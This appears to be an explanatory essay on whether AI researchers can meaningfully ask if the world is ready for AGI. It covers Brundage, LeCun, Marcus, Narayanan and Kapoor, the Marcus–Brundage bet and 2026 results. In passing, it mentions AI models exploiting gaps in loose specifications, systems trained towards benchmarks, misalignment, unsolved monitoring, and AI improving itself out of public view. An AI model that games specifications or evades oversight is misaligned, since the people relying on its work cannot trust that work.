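# Why some AI researchers reject the question of readiness for AGI

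## What the warning about AGI readiness says and who rejects it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ in ways that matter. The companies closest to building it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier AI companies because they make the most capable models. Most of those models are large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text and now run chatbots and software agents. Whether companies and governments are ready for AGI has become a standard question in AI policy. Several well-known researchers think it is the wrong question, or at least badly framed.

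In October 2024, Miles Brundage announced his resignation from OpenAI in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, which gave one of the bluntest answers to the question of AGI readiness. He had worked there for more than six years, most recently as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising the executives and the board. He wrote that no frontier company, including OpenAI, was ready, and that the world was not ready either. He did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial.

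Brundage separated that verdict on current readiness from the question of whether preparations were on track to be sufficient in time, to which he gave no firm answer. He wrote that this depended on how safety and security culture developed inside the companies, how regulation changed their incentives, and facts nobody yet knew about AI capabilities and the difficulty of making AI safe. He did think the remaining gaps were large enough to occupy him for the rest of his career. He had already told OpenAI's executives and board what the company's gaps were but did not list them publicly, so outside readers have to accept the verdict largely on his authority as the person whose job was to assess readiness.

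OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. Its economic researchers moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members went to various teams. In Obsolete's *End of an Era*, the journalist Garrison Lovely compared this to an earlier closure. In May 2024, OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, whose task was to work out how to ensure the safety of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at almost every cognitive task). Lovely suspected that Brundage had given up on persuading the leadership. But Brundage himself said he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent of the industry, and he praised OpenAI's growing investment in safety culture.

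### What "ready for AGI" means

OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition sets a threshold for what a machine can do. Brundage used "ready for AGI" to mean ready to "safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems." His definition describes what companies and governments can do, and it applies at every stage of progress rather than at a particular threshold.

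Brundage acknowledged the mismatch, calling AGI an "overloaded phrase" that suggests a more binary way of thinking than makes sense. His team had been working on a framework of levels of AI to replace it. He therefore already partly agreed with skeptics who object that no single threshold separates ordinary AI from AGI. Their objection applies to his job title and his headline verdict, but not to the definition, since one could drop the word AGI and still ask whether anyone is ready to govern increasingly capable systems.

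OpenAI's own use of the term has loosened since. When it released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing." He said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and that it was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

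The AGI Society, a research association, objected in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that Brockman had named no definition, test or threshold. Its own comparison shows how much results can depend on such choices. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

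If AGI has arrived, the deadline for the world to be ready has passed. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes an essay from that week in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. His claim is narrower than Brundage's verdict because it concerns the companies and not the world, but it supports Brundage's remark that OpenAI's leadership would not disagree with him. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of November, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase. This treats readiness as a matter of degree, which is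 closer to Brundage's levels than to the charter's single threshold.

### Three assumptions behind the strong reading

Many people read more into the warning than Brundage's definition contains. On a strong reading, it describes an emergency in which a known event is coming soon, will change everything when it arrives, and will overwhelm everything now in place to deal with it. That reading requires three assumptions.

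1. AGI is close. If it were many decades away, being unready today would be unremarkable.
2. Reaching AGI would change the world suddenly. If the effects arrived over decades, institutions could adjust as problems showed themselves.
3. Existing safeguards would not be enough. If company testing, liability law and the usual regulators could cope, there would be no gap to warn about.

Brundage thinks AGI is close. In *Time's Up for AI Policy*, written in December 2024 on the day OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model, he said that AI exceeding human performance in nearly every cognitive domain was "almost certain" to be built and deployed within a few years. He noted that companies had trained very large networks to imitate internet text, then improved them through feedback and trial and error. He argued that with enough trial and error, AI can outperform people at any well-defined task. He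 expected no shortage of ideas, chips or energy unless there was a war or a government crackdown. He conceded that the argument was not airtight.

Brundage had once told effective altruists, a community much concerned with AI timelines, that forecasting was not necessarily the best use of their time, because many of the right policies are much the same whenever AGI arrives. In October 2024 he still held that view of the policies, but he had come to believe that most policymakers will not act until a situation looks urgent. Proof that AGI was twenty years off would therefore remove much of his case for urgency but less of his case for the policies.

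Brundage's position on sudden change is weaker than the strong reading requires. He expected that within years, not decades, AI could enable enough growth for people to retire early in comfort, given policies to share the proceeds. But he expected a period before that in which remote work would be easier to automate than other work, and he complained that limited resources and limited understanding of AI were already holding back its benefits. He thinks diffusion, the economists' term for the spread of a technology through an economy and the reorganization that goes with it, can happen fast, but he does not describe a single moment when the world changes.

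He does think existing safeguards are not enough. He argued that private and public interests diverge, and that a company that cannot verify its rivals' safety work will assume they are cutting corners and be tempted to do the same. Commercial incentives encourage some kinds of safety, but he thought it irresponsible to rely on them for risks that are novel, diffuse, or unlikely but catastrophic. One such risk is misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user even though nobody is deliberately misusing it.

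"Not enough" can mean either that current safeguards are too thin or that safeguards of the familiar kind could never work on AGI. Brundage argues the first. In October 2024 he wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute and the office that oversees chip exports, and he looked for measures that existing legal powers allowed because there was little time to build new institutions.

### Brundage's work since 2024

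His later work is consistent with this. In 2025 he cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that launched in January 2026 with the message, as Fortune (2026) put it, that AI companies should not grade their own homework. The Decoder reported that it had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Its staff work on standards, tools and pilot projects so that others can carry out audits, and AVERI mostly does not carry them out itself.

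Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define an audit as outsiders verifying a company's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. By April 2026 Brundage was arguing that auditors should examine the organizations that build AI as well as individual models, according to a summary of an interview in *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). The interview also covered weaknesses in two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In December 2024 he had called for comprehensive US regulation by the end of 2025, but none was in place by then.

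In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage also came close to answering the skeptics directly. He wrote that companies should not be the only ones checking their own safety, whether AI is a "normal technology" or an unusually dangerous one. Electricity and the internet were normal technologies in this sense, and whole industries grew up to deal with their risks. He also presented a comparison showing that AI receives far less outside scrutiny than other technologies that could kill fewer people in one incident. AI systems estimated the scores, and he warned readers not to take the details too seriously, so the comparison illustrates his view more than it supports it. The analogy with older technologies is the better argument, and it depends very little on the three assumptions. He even doubted that government approval before each release, the most drastic form of oversight he mentioned, would often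 be right for AI.

Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that by September 2026 independent auditors had become a key part of plans for controlling frontier AI, but the systems were changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### The skeptics

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his longtime co-author Sayash Kapoor set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform society only as fast as people and organizations adopt it, rather than as fast as laboratories develop it. They also distinguish a system's capability, meaning what it can do when given a task, from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on the access people allow it.

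Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for years. He argues that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence because they lack a good world model, which would let them predict how their surroundings will change, including as a result of their own actions. He is confident that machines with some other design will reach it.

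Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for years that neural networks trained on data alone reason unreliably and must be combined with explicit, rule-like knowledge. Unlike LeCun, he is a prominent advocate of regulation, and in 2023 he urged the US Senate to support new oversight bodies for AI.

| | AGI is close | Reaching AGI would change the world suddenly | Existing safeguards are not enough |
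|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage | Accepts | Accepts fast change, but not a single moment | Accepts |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Leave open | Reject, unless something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern | Accept in part: they want reform and resilience, not drastic controls |
| LeCun | Rejects, if language models are the route | Rejects | Rejects |
| Marcus | Rejects | Leaves open | Accepts |

Little of this is a reply to Brundage. Readers have to infer Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with the warning from their general position, and LeCun's from his. Marcus has engaged Brundage directly on one point, through a bet about AI progress by 2027 that the blogger Scott Alexander discussed. Marcus's newsletter also shared *End of an Era*, Lovely's article about the resignation, though that doesn't amount to a reply.

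Arguments about readiness often mix three claims: that AGI is far off, that AGI is a poor concept, and that no special preparation is needed. The first is a forecast, and new models can provide evidence against it. The second is a judgment about whether the term refers to anything useful, and it could be correct even if extremely capable machines existed. Brundage accepts much of the second claim but expects such machines soon.

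"No special preparation is needed" is a claim about policy, and it doesn't follow from either of the other two claims. Marcus thinks AGI is not close but still wants new regulators, because unreliable systems can already do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor have moved away from the suggestion that things will take care of themselves. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said that no milestone in a company's lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. But he made an exception to the framework for a future break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI and the loop speeds itself up.

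By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were calling for "dramatic institutional change" (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They wanted AI policy to centre on resilience, a society's capacity to limit the damage from shocks and recover from them. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic interventions that presuppose uncontrollable superintelligence, including strict nonproliferation, which uses licences or bans on openly released models to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They therefore disagree with Brundage mostly about what to prepare for, and much less about whether to prepare.

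LeCun comes closest to holding all three claims. He dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialized, and he expects engineers to make AI safe as they build it, much as they did with aircraft. His confidence about safety depends on his forecast that today's models will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the systems that would need the strongest safeguards do not exist yet, and there is still time to design them well.

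## LeCun's and Marcus's doubts that AGI is close

LeCun and Marcus both think the AI industry is wrong to expect AGI soon from large language models. LeCun argues that these models learn from text and so never learn how the physical world behaves. Marcus thinks that any neural network trained only on examples becomes unreliable when a problem differs too much from those examples. They draw different conclusions about policy. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Marcus, by contrast, called self-regulation "not enough" in a PBS News interview, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026).

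### LeCun's case against language models

A large language model is first trained to predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next in the original text. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and many of the patterns of reasoning in human writing. To write an answer, it chooses a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

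At the RAISE summit in Paris in July 2026, LeCun acknowledged that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. But he called them "completely useless, essentially" for video or industrial sensor data, and he pointed to the absence of domestic robots and fully self-driving cars.

LeCun's deeper objection is that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of what they do, a point he made in a lecture that April, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). On his account, a system with a world model can plan by using the current state of the world to predict the result of each action it might take, and comparing those results with its goal before it acts. A language model asked for a plan writes text that resembles a good plan, but next-token training doesn't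 directly require it to predict the state of the world after each step.

That describes how the model is trained, though, and we can't infer from the training method alone what the network learns to compute. A model that has to predict the next move in a written chess game will do better if it keeps track of the board, so it may build a partial world model anyway. Companies have also added trial-and-error training, which lets a model act and learn from the results. GPT-6 Astra's high scores in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 would be hard to explain if it couldn't foresee consequences. But those environments are small and digital, and LeCun's claim is much stronger for physical settings such as kitchens and factories.

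### JEPA and AMI Labs

LeCun thinks that training the same kind of predictor on video would not solve the problem, because most of what happens in the physical world is unpredictable in detail. A model can give a probability to each of about 100,000 tokens, but a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 values, so there are far too many possible images to give each one a probability. Nobody could predict how each leaf on a tree will move from one frame to the next. Video generators avoid this problem by inventing plausible details.

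LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It works roughly as follows:

1. A neural network called an encoder turns the video so far, x, into a compact list of numbers, E(x), known as a representation.
2. An encoder does the same for what happens next, y, giving E(y).
3. A predictor, P, estimates E(y) from E(x) and, if the system is meant to plan, from an action, a.
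4. Training reduces the distance between the estimate P(E(x), a) and the actual E(y).

The system doesn't have to reproduce the pixels, so the encoder can discard the leaves and keep the oncoming car. Becher (2026), in *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*, describes this as filtering out the noise of a messy environment to leave its underlying rules. However, if the encoder gave every video the same representation, the system's predictions would be perfect but useless, so designers have to add a way to keep the representations of different scenes distinct.

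LeCun argues that there is plenty of data for this approach. He estimates that the public text on the internet totals about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes and that roughly as much data reaches a child's visual cortex in the first four years of life, which is a little under 2 megabytes a second for a child awake eleven hours a day. The comparison shows that text is not the only large source of training data. It shows less about how much a model can learn from text, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while people have already condensed a great deal of knowledge into text.

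LeCun objects to the word "general" because he considers human intelligence itself specialized, but this doesn't affect how far away human-level AI is. He told an audience at Brown that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced they were on a good path to human intelligence, without having reached it. His reason was that AI has proved harder than expected throughout its 70-year history. That is a reasonable ground for caution, though it would apply equally to his own approach.

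LeCun left Meta in November 2025 after 12 years. He said that Mark Zuckerberg had supported the world-model project, but that Meta's AI organization had shifted its focus that year to catching up on language models. He also thought the project's likely customers, such as power plants and drug manufacturers, were a poor fit for Meta. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, aims to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan, according to his statement in Fortune (2025). It raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). LeCun is executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun runs the company.

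AMI has shown little so far. LeCun says that V-JEPA models, first developed at Meta, can flag physically impossible events in video. Tech Times's *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that papers from his circle in May 2026 supported the theory behind JEPA but also found current models brittle. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* noted that the spring's theory papers came without model weights or demonstrations. LeCun hoped for industrial uses in 2027. FutureSearch, whose forecaster admits to believing in language models, gave a median date of May 2028 for a first public product, model or programming interface, and a 15% chance that an AMI world model would beat leading language models on a recognized benchmark before 2028.

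LeCun's company AMI is less than a year old, so it can't be expected to have proved its case yet. But its slow start isn't evidence that language models will stall, and if AMI succeeded quickly, human-level AI would be closer.

### Marcus's case against learning from examples alone

Marcus's objection is older than chatbots and would apply to models trained on video as much as to those trained on text. His book *The Algebraic Mind* illustrates it with a network trained to copy binary numbers. The training examples are all even, so every one ends in 0. The network learns to copy other even numbers, but given the odd number 1111, it tends to answer 1110, because it has only seen 0 in the last place. A person notices the rule "for any x, return x" and applies it to anything. Marcus concludes that a reliable system needs explicit symbols, including variables like x and operations that work whatever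 value x takes.

Today's models are trained on so much text that few everyday questions fall far outside it. Marcus argues that the same weakness remains and appears as invented facts and failures on unusual problems. If he is right, more data and chips would make errors rarer without removing their cause. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) wrote that the industry had invested around half a trillion dollars in the idea that scale alone could produce AGI, and that the idea had failed. In an interview with Hoffmann, *'Not on the Best Path'*, he said language models had reached "a point of diminishing returns." He was also unimpressed by reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, and in an essay for Communications of the ACM he treated them as an attempt to rescue language models from inherent limits.

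The claim that scale alone is not enough has held up better than the claim that returns are diminishing. Companies added reasoning and tools to their models, and the models of 2026 can do far more than those of early 2025.

Marcus has not changed his forecast. At a conference in Dubai in December 2026, he said that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and that current systems still lacked reliability and deep understanding, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that people who think AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

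### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage made their disagreement testable with a bet. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Both agreed that that result would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

A panel of judges, chosen by mutual agreement, will decide the bet between Marcus and Brundage. They will judge whether each task is feasible at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has done it. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten entirely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because progress in hardware is unpredictable, so the bet doesn't test LeCun's main claim.

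| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and explain its characters and plot twists | Open |
| Answer questions about a new novel reliably, including what it leaves unstated | Open |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of New York Times length and quality, without obvious hallucinations | Open, and partly a matter of taste |
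| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Looks close |
| Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases | Open |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification or by working with a non-expert | Open |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and nonfiction with little or no human involvement | Depends on taste |
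| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human involvement | Depends on taste |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | Open, with a serious candidate |
| Convert written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Looks met, pending the judges' test |

Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses, and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins. At these 10-to-1 odds, Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is about 91%. The terms fit his claim that same month that such AI was "almost certain" within a few years.

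The odds are much weaker evidence of what Marcus believes, since he only had to think Brundage's chance of winning was below 91% to find the terms attractive. A note added to the bet warns against inferring his beliefs from the odds. Both men also promised to donate their own sums whoever wins, so they are really betting on who chooses the charities.

### The 2026 results and the ten tasks

The strongest evidence for Brundage's view comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up" and give infinite speeds. The proof has been checked in Lean, a programming language that verifies each logical step, Scientific American reported. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about the distribution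 of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the original Lean files, which ran to about 17 million lines. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written checker also found no errors.

Formalization on this scale makes the proof-conversion task look within current ability, though the test is a little different. After a mathematician raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage relaxed the test. The AI now has to convert all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas, and the papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or close to those that are.

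The discovery task is harder to score because it is unclear how much humans contributed and whether the result shifted a paradigm. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 AI agents had found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, which sounds like little human involvement. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted a method after learning that he and Alpöge were using it, which OpenAI denies. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, Brumfiel (2026) reported that some mathematicians had learned little from the proof.

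Marcus (2026) raised similar doubts about the Riemann proof in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, two days after its announcement. He called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. He argued that if AGI had arrived, Claude would not have needed him. He also described the 250,000-page proof as "hardly elegant" and said he had heard of no new techniques in it.

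His point about guidance is sound. According to Anthropic, Claude had earlier failed to solve the same problem, though that attempt produced a lesser result. His other criticisms have held up less well. Alpöge says he steered the work to the right setting, Claude far outpaced him near the end, and the argument grew from new ideas. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #196* that within days Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

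Even the shorter proof is well over 10,000 lines of machine-checked code, but it doesn't satisfy the coding task. An expert worked from an exact mathematical statement, whereas the bet asks for bug-free software from a plain-language description or a non-expert's instructions. In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, the programmer jay kruer (2026) argues that this difference is enormous. Models learn to exploit gaps in a loose specification, and a tight one can take more work than writing the program. By his account, processor projects employ about three times as many specification and validation engineers as designers.

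ARC-AGI-3 is the most relevant evidence on the video game task, though its puzzles are simpler than most commercial games. The film and novel tasks are difficult because of the words "reliably" and "without making up anything," which require more than a good average score. Invented citations should be among the easier errors to remove from a legal brief, because software can look up every case cited.

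Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. Even if AI manages the other seven, he still needs one of the three that require prize-level work (the books, the screenplays or the scientific discovery). If those three were independent and equally likely, each would need about a 55% chance of success to give him a 91% chance overall. One reader commented that prize-level work requires more than average human ability, so a win for Marcus would be weak evidence that AGI remained distant.

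A Metaculus forecast with 54 participants, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%. The forecast is undated, so it may not reflect the 2026 results.

### Whether proof checkers rescue the skeptics

Language models had help in producing the mathematical results. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over years. Marcus counts this as support for his view, because Lean is the kind of explicit symbolic system he wants to combine with neural networks. In 2024 he predicted that formal checking would help mathematics more than other fields.

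Marcus is right about the method, but it doesn't follow that AGI is far off. Brundage's warning applies to whatever systems companies build, including those with symbolic tools. If such tools were what AI systems lacked, companies have begun to add them. Lean rejects invalid steps, but something else has to propose the valid ones, and in these proofs a language model proposed many of them. This weakens Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because Deep Blue was built for chess and Claude is a general-purpose model.

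The mathematics is easier to reconcile with LeCun's view. He grants that language models handle sequences of symbols well, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, and a formal proof is a sequence of symbols. His prediction about robots could be entirely correct without ruling out AGI, because AGI in the usual sense requires matching people at most cognitive tasks, and a system could do that and still be unable to clear a table.

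The best remaining argument that AGI is far off is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. The proof checker Lean can test a proof without human judgment, and researchers can use its results to train and correct a model. Business, biology and medicine have no equivalent, and mistakes there may take months or years to discover. It is still uncertain how far the progress in mathematics will carry over to such work. The bet's film, novel and legal tasks would test this more directly than a proof of another famous theorem.

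## Narayanan and Kapoor's case that AGI is not a threshold

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whenever a laboratory reaches AGI, on whatever definition, the slow process of adopting it across the economy will still lie ahead. Their argument does not depend on when AGI arrives, whereas LeCun and Marcus would have been wrong about the date if it arrived next year.

### What "normal" means

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor class even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be normal in their sense and still remake an economy. Narayanan told a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026 that AI was transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution and said, "We're not AI skeptics." He and Kapoor reject the view of AI as a separate species that will determine its own future and ours. They think people can continue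 to treat AI as a tool and that its largest effects will take decades. They offer this as their median expectation, without giving it a probability.

### From invention to diffusion

The forecast depends on how much has to happen before a new method affects the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor divide this process into four stages.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | The cost of computing, and a habit of crowding around popular ideas |
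| Product development | Companies turn the methods into something people can use | Costly errors, and know-how that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use the product | Old habits and workflows, and safety rules in fields such as medicine |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organizations change to suit it | The time it takes to restructure firms, retrain staff and change laws |

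Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the limit on product development by comparing games with driving. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to play chess at a superhuman level in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic tests, which produced better data. The process took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous and developers could only expand their tests gradually.

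Some errors stay hidden until a product is in use. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its accuracy in testing came partly from diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Their main example of diffusion is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. A steam-powered factory typically ran its machines by belts from a central shaft, and the shaft's position determined where the machines stood. Owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else gained little. The large gains came once owners rebuilt factories around the production line, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing how they were hired and trained.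 Electricity hardly showed in the productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that releasing an AI model only makes a tool available. A new model can reach millions of people on the day of its release, whereas factories had to buy motors and wiring to use electricity. But people still have to find out what the model is good for, change how they work and learn where it goes wrong.

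Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that once machines do a task cheaply, the task loses value and people move to work that machines can't yet do. If AGI means outperforming people at most economically valuable work, the tasks that count keep changing. But this argument holds only while there are still tasks that people do better or more cheaply, and people who expect AGI soon doubt that such tasks will remain.

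### Why AGI is unlike the atomic bomb

In May 2025, after OpenAI's o3 model led the economist Tyler Cowen to say he had seen AGI, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AGI is not a milestone* in their newsletter. They contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. Nobody could doubt that the bomb worked, and its use immediately affected the war and world politics. They expect AGI's arrival to be open to doubt and to have no such immediate effects.

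On observability, they sort the many definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each.

- **Impact.** OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether it outperforms people at most valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such a system would matter enormously, but they say the definition describes the state of the world and not a property of the machine. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on patients, for example. No laboratory test can settle that, so we would learn that AGI had arrived only in retrospect.
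- **Internals.** Other researchers ask whether a system understands causes or learns new skills as a person does. That is hard to observe, so they rely on proxies such as the Turing test, and engineers then build systems that pass without the humanlike insides. AI could also transform the economy while still lacking some of a toddler's understanding, which makes this kind of definition too strict.
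- **Behaviour.** Most definitions use benchmark scores, which companies can train towards without making a system useful. The forecasting site Metaculus defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

A test from November 2026 supports the complaint about benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

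Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans. Their view fits what happened in September 2026, when Greg Brockman said that OpenAI had reached AGI and no contract depended on his remark.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there is no date or event to be ready for. They were not replying to Brundage, but their argument bears directly on his question. In their view, a government that wants to know whether it will be ready for AGI in 2028 would do better to ask how hospitals, courts and firms are using the AI they already have, and how fast it could respond if one of those uses went wrong.

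Brundage could accept much of this, since his own definition of readiness contains no threshold. But he would object to Narayanan and Kapoor's focus on deployment. They wrote in September 2025 that the speed of development was less of a worry because benefits and risks come from deployment, whereas he wants external auditors inside the companies that develop the models.

### What the 2026 adoption figures show

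The survey evidence in the original essay is now out of date. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 16% of US employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. These surveys measure different things from the 2024 estimate, so comparing them with it doesn't give a growth rate. They do show that most American workers weren't using AI at work every day nearly four years after ChatGPT came out.

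Software is a harder test for the thesis, because programmers took up AI early and face few safety rules. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern. If writing code no longer limits how fast projects are finished, something else must, perhaps review, testing or deciding what is worth building.

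None of these figures can show how fast a future system would spread, because they come from AI that people have to check and fit into their existing work. A system that could learn a job by itself might need much less reorganization around it. The figures also do little to show which side of the argument is right, since someone who expects AI to improve itself inside a few companies before it changes the world would also expect modest figures until then.

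### Whether the fastest adopters set the pace

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying sepsis software, when the boldest users will determine how quickly AI spreads. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this happened without any decision by a hospital or law firm, because people can easily consult a chatbot the way a lawyer consults a paralegal.

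This weakens the claim that safety concerns keep AI out of important work more than it weakens the claim about economic transformation. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan hasn't changed how the hospital runs, much as a new motor didn't change the factory. But the AI Futures Project makes a stronger version of the objection: average adoption hardly matters, because in its scenario the users who count are the AI companies, the government and the military.

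It also disputes the claimed limit on the speed of learning. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Self-driving cars needed two decades, but that may show only that today's AI requires far more data than a person does. Nothing guarantees that this gap will last, or that human learning is the fastest possible.

That is a good reply to the driving example. A teenager learning to drive already has about sixteen years of experience of the physical world, but future AI might get the equivalent from simulations and other tasks. The reply is weaker when the delay doesn't depend on the learner. Whoever runs a drug trial has to wait to see whether patients recover, however clever the person or machine that designed it.

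Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked Narayanan related questions in April 2025. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he accepted that it would count against his thesis if AI skills transferred strongly from games or simulations to open-ended tasks. Cotra was most worried that companies would use AI almost entirely for their own research, and that the public would see little until very capable systems appeared within a few years. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he expected much of the learning to require deployment with real users.

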